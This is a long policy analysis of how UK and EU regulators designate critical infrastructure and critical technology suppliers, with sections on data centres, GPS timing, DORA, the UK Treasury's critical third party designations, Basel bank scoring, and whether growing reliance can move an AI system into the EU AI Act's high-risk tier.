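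The UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. They were the first addition since space and defence in 2015, according to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. By then hospitals, banks and most large companies already relied on them. In July 2022 two data centres serving one NHS trust had failed in a heatwave, which took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals.

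In the announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited a more recent incident, the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024 and disrupted software at 60 per cent of GP practices in the UK. The incident showed how much harm a shared failure could do, but it was an odd argument for protecting data centres, since the fault was in software and the buildings were unaffected. A prominent incident can lead a government to approve a designation that would not have prevented it.

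The designation gave data centre operators a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and help in coordinating the emergency services during an incident. Industry welcomed it, perhaps partly because it imposed no new obligations. The government said the designation would encourage investment and announced it alongside a proposed £3.75 billion data centre. A minister later cited the designation in support of easier planning rules (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

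Eighteen months after the designation, the UK government acknowledged in *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, that the sector still had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience. A bill now before Parliament would require operators to manage risks, take steps to keep their services running and report significant incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which could inspect operators and fine them.

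The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it in June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The two houses have not yet agreed on a final text. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords will consider the latest Commons changes on 7 December. After the bill becomes law, ministers will still need to make further regulations to bring the data centre duties into force. Data centres will therefore have been designated critical infrastructure for well over two years before the duties apply.

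The duties would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of power for IT equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Electrical capacity is easy to check, but it doesn't show whose computers are inside. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, accepted in committee that capacity was a proxy, in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Narayan said that separate provisions on critical suppliers would partly cover a small data centre that an essential service relied on. (Financial regulators have their own powers over suppliers to banks.)

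Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a more direct solution in August. Her amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let Ofcom bring a data centre of any size under the bill if an incident there would significantly affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would look in particular at the data centre's customers and its connections to essential services. To assess dependence this way, Ofcom would need information about customers that power measurements don't provide. Another of her amendments was meant to establish whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers large language models and chatbots.

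Space had been critical national infrastructure for 11 years when Baroness Northover proposed an amendment, on the same list, that would require ministers to bring the sector, including satellite timing, into the bill's security regime.

### GPS and the option of relying on it less

The US Department of Defense began developing GPS in 1973 to guide its forces. Each satellite carries atomic clocks, and a receiver finds its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. This also makes an inexpensive receiver a very accurate clock. Phone companies began using GPS time to synchronize their masts, grid operators to align measurements from distant power lines, and financial firms to timestamp trades. These uses required no change to the satellites' signals, and the operators of the satellites had no list of who was using them.

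In January 2016, while the US Air Force was retiring an old GPS satellite, some of the others began to broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 microseconds. Positioning was largely unaffected, but alarms went off in telecoms and broadcasting equipment for hours.

In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019), the research institute RTI International estimated that a full GPS outage would cost the US private sector about $1 billion a day. That figure is an average over an assumed 30-day outage, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an outage lasting one afternoon. Phone networks' losses would start low and grow as their backup clocks drifted, while a delivery company might be most disorganised on the first morning. RTI also found that the loss could be 50 per cent higher during the spring planting season, when many farmers steer their tractors by GPS.

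RTI separately estimated the benefits of GPS since the 1980s at about $1.4 trillion by comparing it with the older technologies people would otherwise have used. That figure is a poor guide to the losses if GPS were withdrawn, because much of the older equipment is gone.

The US government removed some of that equipment itself. In 2001 a Department of Transportation research centre warned that transport was becoming dependent on GPS and needed backups, and in 2004 a presidential directive ordered the department to develop them. But in 2010 the government switched off Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft had used for navigation, to save about $190 million over five years. At RTI's average rate, a GPS outage would cost that much in less than five hours. This comparison overstates Loran-C's value, because few people still used it and it would have needed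 an upgrade to replace much of what GPS does. Still, it shows how a backup can look wasteful in a year when nothing fails. In 2018 Congress called for a new ground-based timing system to be ready within two years, but the system was not ready by then.

Officials had thus understood the problem with GPS for almost two decades before they acted on it. GPS never became one of the 16 critical sectors, but CISA included timing in its list of functions in 2019, and in February 2020 President Trump issued an executive order on the responsible use of positioning, navigation and timing services. The order describes responsible use as deliberate and informed by the risks, so that losing or corrupting the signal "minimally affects" security, the economy and public health.

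Most of the order was about GPS users. It told federal agencies to help infrastructure operators find out where they relied on such signals, to test what would happen without them, and to prepare contract terms that would encourage suppliers to build products that could cope with their loss. It also told the Department of Commerce to provide an accurate time source that did not depend on satellites. The order did not require private phone companies and banks to do anything, which is a serious limit because they would have to pay for a good backup clock, while the satellite signal is free.

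The Congressional Research Service describes the broader idea as resilience, which means making any single component less critical. This is an alternative to treating a system's importance as fixed and spending more to protect it. If the telecoms operator rehired seven clerks, it could process 1,000 tickets a day by hand instead of 300, and the backlog after a five-day outage would fall from 8,500 tickets to 5,000. The operator would not have to change the tool, but it would have to pay seven salaries every year, even in years when the tool never failed.

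## Cloud computing and the designation of critical suppliers in finance

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage and software from a company that runs them in its own data centres. Banks first used it for nonessential work, but many now run essential services on it. The EU and the UK responded with laws that let public authorities oversee a supplier as a critical third party because many financial firms rely on it, regardless of what the supplier designed its product to do. These laws are among the existing rules that come closest to basing a risk tier on dependence.

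### How banks came to rely on the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began renting out storage and servers in 2006. Customers paid for what they used and could stop at any time. This suited work that could wait, such as testing new software. Banks kept payments and customer accounts on machines in their own buildings, so a failure of the rented servers was only an inconvenience.

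In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in guidance that it saw no fundamental reason why financial firms could not use the cloud, provided they managed the risks. Capital One, a large American bank, closed the last of its eight data centres in 2020 and moved its work to AWS. By that year more than 65 per cent of UK firms used the same four companies for cloud infrastructure, according to a 2022 Treasury policy statement.

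Banks also began renting more than plain servers. A bank can copy its software from a plain rented server to a similar one elsewhere. But cloud companies also offer their own databases, login systems and analysis tools, which save programmers months of work and differ somewhat between suppliers. A bank that builds on these has to rewrite part of its software before it can leave. It may also have to retrain its engineers, and if it has sold its data centre, it can't move back there.

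The cloud market is concentrated. Synergy Research, which tracks cloud spending, estimated that Amazon had 29 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Market shares don't show how hard it is to leave a provider, but the UK's competition authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switched in a year. That may partly reflect customer satisfaction, but the authority also found technical and commercial barriers to switching, including charges for moving data out.

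Banks rely on IT more than their spending on it suggests. *Cybersécurité : le secteur financier face aux risques de dépendance* (Beau, 2026), a speech Beau gave as first deputy governor of the Banque de France, cites a European Central Bank (ECB) estimate that European banks' IT budgets came to nearly 3 per cent of their net banking income in 2024. Yet a bank that lost its computers could hardly approve a card payment. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, is still working out how exposed they are. In November, *Banques : la BCE va examiner leur dépendance au cloud* (Libnanews, 2026) reported that the ECB plans a targeted review of their dependence on the cloud.

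### Cloud outages and the CrowdStrike failure

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for nearly 15 hours. It began in the system that manages the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Several copies of an automatic program update those addresses. One copy had fallen behind and wrote an old set over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set during routine cleanup, which left no addresses. The database was still running, but other software could not find it.

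AWS engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but most of the outage came after this repair. The system that starts new servers relied on DynamoDB and had already built up a backlog it could not clear. A system that spreads traffic between servers later began to take healthy ones out of use.

The complaints site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports from over 60 countries. In the UK, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. AWS runs some of its worldwide functions from Virginia, so its customers elsewhere can depend on those data centres without having chosen them.

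Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud for about eight hours and took down many websites, including NatWest's. První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026) cites later outages, at Google Cloud in October 2026 and at Microsoft in November, as evidence of how vulnerable European finance is. It gives no cause, duration or list of affected banks for either outage, so these examples add little to the evidence from 2025.

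The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was caused by a faulty software update, not a cloud outage, though people often group it with these incidents. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' own computers as well as on rented ones, and the company updates it frequently. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them one at a time.

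The two kinds of failure need different fallbacks. A bank with a tested copy of its systems at a second cloud company could have kept working through the AWS outage, but the copy would not have helped in July 2024 if the bank's Windows machines at both companies ran CrowdStrike. A regulator who asks only how many cloud companies a bank uses would miss this shared dependence.

Outside suppliers are involved in a large share of the financial sector's technology failures, though estimates vary. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, puts the share at one third, citing the first annual report on incidents under the EU's new rules. První zprávy quotes Beau's figure of 60 per cent for serious incidents in France, which includes incidents linked only indirectly to suppliers. That wider definition may explain much of the gap.

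### How the EU identifies critical suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, exchanges and other EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of information and communications technology (ICT), test their systems and report serious incidents. It also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, designate ICT suppliers as critical.

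The process starts with each firm's register of its contracts for ICT services, which separates those that support "critical or important functions" from the rest, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out. A function qualifies if, for example, its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services. Firms also record how hard each important supplier would be to replace. National supervisors pass the registers on, so the three authorities can see which suppliers appear repeatedly.

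The authorities then apply the four criteria in Springlex's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these into a two-step test. In the first step, a supplier must reach certain numerical thresholds, which count only services that support critical or important functions. In the second, the authorities use their judgement.

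| Criterion | Figures for the first step | Questions for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on financial services if the supplier failed on a large scale | At least 10% of the firms in one category, with at least 10% of that category's assets | How badly would firms suffer without the service? Does the supplier rely on the same subcontractors? |
| Importance of the firms that rely on the supplier | One globally systemic bank, three other systemic banks, or one of these with a score above 3,000. Also one systemic exchange, clearing house or similar body, or three other systemic firms | How far do these firms depend on one another? |
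| Reliance for critical or important functions, direct or through subcontractors | None of its own | Is the service vital to the firms' work? |
| Substitutability | At least 10% of the firms in one category have no alternative supplier, or would find it highly difficult to move to one | Are there real alternatives, even partial ones? |

This measures dependence better than a plain count of customers. A bank that uses a supplier only for its staff newsletter doesn't count, and the asset test gives large firms more weight. But the authorities consider how badly firms would suffer without the service, the question closest to withdrawal loss, only in the second step, after a supplier has passed every numerical test. On a literal reading, a company that served only clearing houses could never qualify, however vital it was, because it would have no systemic banks among its customers.

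The 10 per cent thresholds also represent different numbers of firms in different categories. DORA covers about 20 kinds of firm. The EU has thousands of banks, so 10 per cent of them is hundreds, but in a category with ten members a single customer is 10 per cent.

The Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 22.2.2024 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2024) records that several respondents to the consultations thought the thresholds were too low and would bring in too many suppliers. Some also proposed defining migration as difficult only if it was impossible or would take something like 12 months and 5 per cent of a firm's IT budget. The final regulation uses only the phrase "highly difficult", so a lot depends on how each firm interprets it.

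A supplier that looks critical receives a notice and has six weeks to submit a reasoned statement, which can include evidence against designation. If the authorities designate the supplier, oversight must start within a month after they notify it, and the supplier must inform its financial customers. The authorities update the list of critical suppliers every year. A supplier not on the list can apply to be added, and the authorities must decide within six months.

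### What designation allows the EU to do

One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. According to the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the overseer checks whether the supplier manages the risks it poses to financial firms. These checks cover the supplier's plans for recovering from failures and its arrangements for customers who want to move their data elsewhere. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, such as altering contract terms that create a single point of failure or not handing critical work to a risky subcontractor outside the EU.

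A supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or does not report its response to recommendations faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with annual revenue of €365 billion could pay up to €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion over six months.

A supplier does not face the penalty merely for rejecting a recommendation, but it must explain its reasons. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is least convincing when firms depend most on the supplier. If banks could not work without it, an order to stop using it would cause the loss that the law tries to prevent.

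Oversight is also weaker when a supplier's premises are outside the EU. An American cloud company must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation to keep its financial customers. But overseers can inspect its premises in the United States only if the company consents and the American authorities do not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) warn in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that European control over the cloud companies could therefore remain limited.

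### The UK's judgement-based test

Under *Critical third parties*, a chapter of the UK's main financial services act, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes that a failure or disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much the supplier's services matter to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them, but the law sets no numerical thresholds.

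A financial regulator usually starts the process by recommending a supplier. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the company, and that letter begins a three-month period. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the whole procedure at about six months.

Once a supplier is designated, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee it. The regulators can set binding rules, collect information and investigate, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Their powers cover only the resilience of services for UK financial firms. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) emphasises that those firms must still manage their own suppliers.

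The British test suits a supplier with few but vital customers. The Treasury could designate a company that served a single clearing house if its failure might destabilise the whole system, without having to show that it met any 10 per cent threshold. The disadvantage is that the law doesn't require the Treasury to act, so it can put off a decision while it gathers views. The EU authorities have to publish a list every year, and a company with high figures on their criteria is hard to overlook.

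### How regulators score the largest banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, devised a score for globally systemic banks. The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause, regardless of how likely it is to fail, much as withdrawal loss does for an AI system.

The score has five categories, each worth 20 per cent:

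- **Size** is the bank's total exposures, which include its loans and some commitments it has not yet paid out.
- **Interconnectedness** covers what it owes to other financial firms, what they owe to it, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability** covers services that customers might struggle to get elsewhere, such as processing payments and holding securities on behalf of investors.
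- **Complexity** covers derivatives and assets that are hard to value or sell.
- **Cross-border activity** covers claims and liabilities in other countries.

In each category, the Committee calculates the bank's share of the total for a group of the world's largest banks and expresses it in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. The bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores. For example, a bank with 300 points for size, 200 for interconnectedness, 400 for substitutability, 100 for complexity and 250 for cross-border activity scores 250, which puts it in the second of five buckets. A bank in a higher bucket must have more of its own capital, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, to absorb losses.

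| Bucket | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

A bank's duties rise in steps as it becomes more important, but a technology supplier is either designated as critical or not. A company that barely qualifies therefore has the same formal status as AWS, though overseers can still scrutinize one more closely than the other.

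The bank score and DORA also treat substitutability very differently. The Basel Committee capped that category at 500 points because a few banks that dominate payments and custody were scoring higher than it had intended. After averaging, the category can add at most 100 points, and the first bucket starts at 130. An irreplaceable bank that scored nothing in the other categories would therefore fall short, unless supervisors overruled the score. Under DORA, a supplier cannot be designated critical if everyone could easily replace it.

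DORA's test for systemic bank customers uses a related score. EU countries rate their systemic banks on a similar scale, on which the scores of all the banks in a country add up to 10,000. A single bank scoring above 3,000, roughly 30 per cent of its country's banking system by these measures, can satisfy the test.

A points system would be harder to build for AI suppliers than for banks. Banks' scores come largely from financial statements and supervisory returns, but nobody publishes figures on what customers would lose without an AI supplier. Even good figures can be manipulated. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed averaging banks' figures over the year, because some banks appeared to shrink their activities just before the year-end date used for scoring.

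### The companies on the lists

The EU authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical on 18 November 2025. The suppliers' services range from core infrastructure to business and data services, according to the authorities' statement, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (ESMA, 2025). The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the telecoms company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

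On the day the EU list appeared, an outage at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, interrupted ChatGPT and many other services for hours. Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike is on the EU or the UK list, so a supplier's failure can be serious even if the supplier is not listed. The authorities may still have been right to leave them out, since a company can disrupt much of the internet without supporting critical functions at enough financial firms.

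The UK Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, covering the British or European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The designations took effect three days later. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury expects the total to remain small, although the law sets no limit.

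Five of the nine belong to groups that are also on the EU list. BlackRock is not on that list, although financial institutions use its Aladdin platform to manage investments. This may be because DORA exempts financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms. Form3, which processes payments, runs its services on several clouds at once. That protects it and its customers from an outage at one cloud, but a failure in Form3's own software would still harm customers.

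Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on either list. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but they qualified as cloud companies, and the UK's oversight applies only to particular services that a designated company sells.

### Five years from recognition to oversight

How long these measures took depends on the start date. The table counts from the first major public step that treated the reliance as a risk to the whole financial system. In the EU, this was the Commission's proposal for DORA in September 2020. In the UK, it came in July 2021, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on suppliers outside finance could increase risks to financial stability, as Regulation Tomorrow recounts.

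| Stage | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | September 2020 | July 2021 |
| Law complete | December 2022 | June 2023 |
| Rules in effect | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Oversight in operation | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| **Total delay** | **5 years 4 months** | **5 years** |

The EU's final date comes from Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), which describes EU oversight as fully operational since January 2026. Counting from December 2017, when the European Banking Authority issued recommendations on outsourcing to the cloud, would lengthen the delay to about eight years. Neither figure includes the time before officials noticed the problem, because nobody recorded when banks could no longer easily leave their cloud providers.

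Much of the delay came from making laws, a step the authorities will not have to repeat for the next kind of supplier. But British ministers took another 18 months after the rules came into effect to designate any supplier, and the AWS outage happened during that time.

The EU's yearly cycle could also be slow. Suppose a group of banks starts to rely on an AI developer in February 2027. If supervisors collect registers of contracts as they stood at the end of each year, this reliance would first appear in the data submitted in early 2028. On the first round's timetable, supervisors would designate the developer in November 2028, 21 months after the reliance began.

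### Whether an AI developer would qualify

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers critical to UK finance. The Treasury has since designated cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. In November, the ECB recommended that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

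EU officials went further at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, where they indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Banks might feel safer buying from a supplier that regulators inspect, which may explain the companies' interest. A developer that applied now would be entitled to a decision within six months, without waiting for the registers to be updated.

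Without an application, designation could depend on how the authorities count customers. Banks can often buy the same model either from its developer or through a cloud company. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A bank that buys through a cloud company has a contract with that company and may have none with the developer.

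In a hypothetical EU with 1,000 banks, 130 use one developer's model for critical or important functions. Sixty have contracts with the developer and 90 use the model through a cloud company, so 20 banks do both. None of the 130 is a globally systemic bank or has a score above 3,000.

| First-step test | Threshold | Direct contracts only | Including cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of banks | 10% | 6% | 13% |
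| Share of banks' assets | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Systemic banks | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Systemic clearing houses or similar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banks that would find it highly difficult to move | 10% | 4% | 7% or 11% |

If the authorities counted only direct contracts, the developer would fail every test. If they also counted cloud customers, it would pass the first four, and the last would depend on how difficult banks said a move would be. Seventy banks say it would be highly difficult. Another 40 say it would be easy, because they could choose a different model from the cloud company's menu that afternoon. If these 40 allowed for the time to retest their software and retrain their staff, they would also say a move would be highly difficult, and the share of banks saying so would rise from 7 to 11 per cent.

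The Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude. Most people would call that highly difficult, but it would fall short of the 12-month definition that respondents suggested to the EU.

DORA gives some support for including the cloud customers. Its third criterion, reliance for critical or important functions, expressly covers indirect reliance through subcontractors, and the introduction to the Commission's regulation says the authorities should assess subcontractors too. But the third criterion has no figure of its own and applies in full only at the second step. The formulas for the first step refer simply to firms that receive ICT services from the supplier. It is also debatable whether a developer is a subcontractor when a cloud company runs its own copy of the model under licence.

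The UK Treasury could act without first settling any of this. It could assess what would happen across all 130 banks if the model became unavailable.

Which customers to count also depends on the kind of failure. If the developer's own servers went down, the 70 banks that use the model only through the cloud company might notice nothing. All 130 banks would be exposed to an error in the model itself, and probably to its permanent withdrawal. DORA's first criterion concerns a supplier's "large scale operational failure to provide its services", which describes an outage well but is a poor description of a model that answers every request promptly and misjudges the same loan applications at all 130 banks.

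## What AI law does when reliance grows

The EU's AI Act has no rule that raises a system's tier because people have come to rely on it. Under DORA, financial supervisors update their list of critical suppliers every year, but nobody has to reassess the telecoms operator's ticket tool when the operator's clerks leave. A few phrases in the Act could still make growing reliance legally relevant.

### How the AI Act classifies the ticket tool

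A system is high-risk under the Act in two cases. The first is when it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

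These duties are not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated this October, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on intended purpose, and a disclaimer won't keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the sales material promotes a high-risk use. Reliance can therefore affect a system's tier indirectly. If the ticket tool's provider learns that operators depend on it to find faults on emergency lines and starts to advertise this, the tool's tier may need to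 be reviewed, because advertising helps define its intended purpose. A rival provider whose customers are equally dependent could avoid that review by not advertising their reliance.

The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the draft's test as whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, gives a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example that meets this test. It lists "trouble tickets management" among systems that improve service but have no direct safety function.

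The ticket tool is therefore outside the high-risk tier both at launch and three years later. A tool that ranked the emergency calls themselves would be high-risk from its first day, because Annex III lists that use separately.

The draft also limits the entry to systems used by organisations that a member state has identified as critical entities under the resilience directive, according to a paragraph quoted in Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by a compliance software company. A government could therefore change one condition of the tool's tier by adding the operator to its list. But it would be judging how much the country relies on the operator, not how much the operator relies on the tool.

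The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, though Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators.

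### Whether a system is necessary

The Commission's examples are inconsistent about whether it matters that infrastructure can run without an AI system. A system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges is high-risk, even though the Service Desk notes that the bridge's managers do not need it and compares it to an emergency button. But a tool that analyses traffic flow is not high-risk, partly because traffic systems can function without it, and a translation tool for public transport is high-risk partly because staff need it.

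The bridge example follows the Act's introduction, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. Read literally, this means that dependence on a system weakens the case for calling it a safety component. An operator that could no longer run its repair service without the ticket tool would have a weaker case than one that kept the tool as an extra precaution.

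### The failure test

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. The second criterion fits dependence much better. The draft guidelines on products give the example of AI that improves the efficiency of a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The European Commission counts loss of availability as a kind of failure, but excludes minor service degradation and purely financial loss from the relevant harms.

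The Omnibus added both ideas to the Act's classification rules. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as service efficiency or automation are not safety components. Another paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

At launch, an outage of the ticket tool would have endangered nobody, but now it could delay repairs to emergency lines. The answer to the failure test has therefore changed from no to yes, although the tool is the same.

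Even so, the argument would probably fail. Annex III covers systems that providers *intend* as safety components, and the draft requires a direct link between the system and the harm. It excludes, for example, a tool that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a forecasting error could affect the grid's stability and cause supply failures, but considers the link too indirect. The link between a ticket tool and the harm is at least as indirect.

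One counterargument is that the Commission counts the obstruction of ambulances among the dangers of a malfunctioning traffic-light system, and an unrepaired phone line can delay an ambulance too. The draft also came out two months before the Omnibus became law, so the final guidelines may treat the failure test differently, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Routes to a higher tier

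The Act contains several procedures that might bring a higher tier or lead to one.

| Route | Who can start it | What has to happen | Is growing reliance enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intended purpose (Articles 3 and 25) | Provider, deployer or another company | Somebody gives the system a high-risk use | No |
| Substantial modification (Articles 3 and 25) | Whoever modifies the system | Somebody changes a system that is already high-risk | No |
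| Correction of a provider's assessment | Market surveillance authority | The authority finds that the system belongs in the high-risk tier | Only if the failure test applies |
| Change to the high-risk list (Article 7) | Commission | The Commission finds a use at least as risky as those on the list | No, but it counts as evidence |
| Periodic review (Article 112) | Commission | The Commission assesses whether the list needs changing | No |
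| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider of a high-risk system | The provider collects data on how the system performs | No |

An operator that gives a low-tier system a high-risk purpose takes on a provider's duties under Article 25. Dismissing clerks does not change what the ticket tool is for. But the Act defines intended purpose to include the "context and conditions of use" in the provider's documents. If the instructions told operators to keep enough staff to sort a full day's tickets by hand, an operator with only 3 clerks would be using the tool outside its stated conditions. That might breach a contract, but the tier would rise only if the new use were high-risk.

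If an operator turns a system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation and explain the known ways the system fails, unless the provider clearly specified that nobody was to make that change. Many providers will presumably specify this, which would leave the operator with a manufacturer's responsibilities for a model it cannot inspect.

A substantial modification is a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed. Article 25 applies the term only to systems that are already high-risk, so a substantial modification cannot move a system out of a low tier.

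Authorities can correct a provider's misclassification of its system. They may have to when the provider relies on an exemption for certain limited tasks in the Annex III areas, such as flagging departures from earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment. Suppose a tool flags emergency calls whose priority looks inconsistent with past practice, and call-takers gradually stop setting priorities themselves. The exemption no longer fits, because there is no longer a human assessment for the tool to check. Reliance has changed the system's tier here, but only by changing what the tool is used for. The ticket tool never needed the exemption, because its use is not listed in Annex III.

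### Changing the high-risk list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can block the change. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, how widely people use such systems, how much harm the systems have already caused, how easy the outcome is to reverse, and how far the people affected depend on that outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out.

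This last criterion concerns people, such as loan applicants, who are subject to decisions a system helps make. It fits someone with a dead phone line fairly well, since that person has no say in how the operator sorts faults. It fits the operator less well, because an organisation can be unable to work without a system that makes no decisions about it.

A change to Annex III would also apply to a whole category of systems. Suppose 50 operators use ticket tools on emergency lines, and 5 of them no longer have enough clerks to take over from the tool. If the Commission added this use to the annex, the other 45 operators' tools would move to the same tier. Keeping their clerks would not change that, so they would have less reason to keep them.

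Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list needs changing. The first assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May. The Commission had consulted member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation and analysed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. It made no changes to Annex III. Many governments thought changes would be premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

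Several respondents had asked for the critical infrastructure entry to cover systems "integral to infrastructure reliability and continuity". That change would be a large step towards a tier based on dependence, and could well include the ticket tool. The European Commission did not reject the idea, and promised to monitor how intensively organisations use such systems and what harm they cause.

The Commission's next assessment will need better evidence than its first. The OECD database draws on public sources, mostly news reports, and a tool that has worked without interruption for three years doesn't make the news, even though people often depend most on such tools. The first review was also slow. Its report came out ten months after the consultation closed in July 2025, and the next assessment is due this year. Adding a new area to Annex III would take longer, because the Commission does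 not have to report on the areas until August 2028.

### Monitoring and older systems

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Such data might show that a scheduling program had come to rely on a ticket tool. But the duty does not apply to low-tier systems, so the ticket tool's provider would not have to monitor it until someone had raised its tier for another reason. Even then, the monitoring would mainly check that the tool still met the Act's requirements, which do not limit how much customers rely on it.

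An older tool that moves into a higher tier might not have to meet that tier's requirements. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines give the date as 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to start. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

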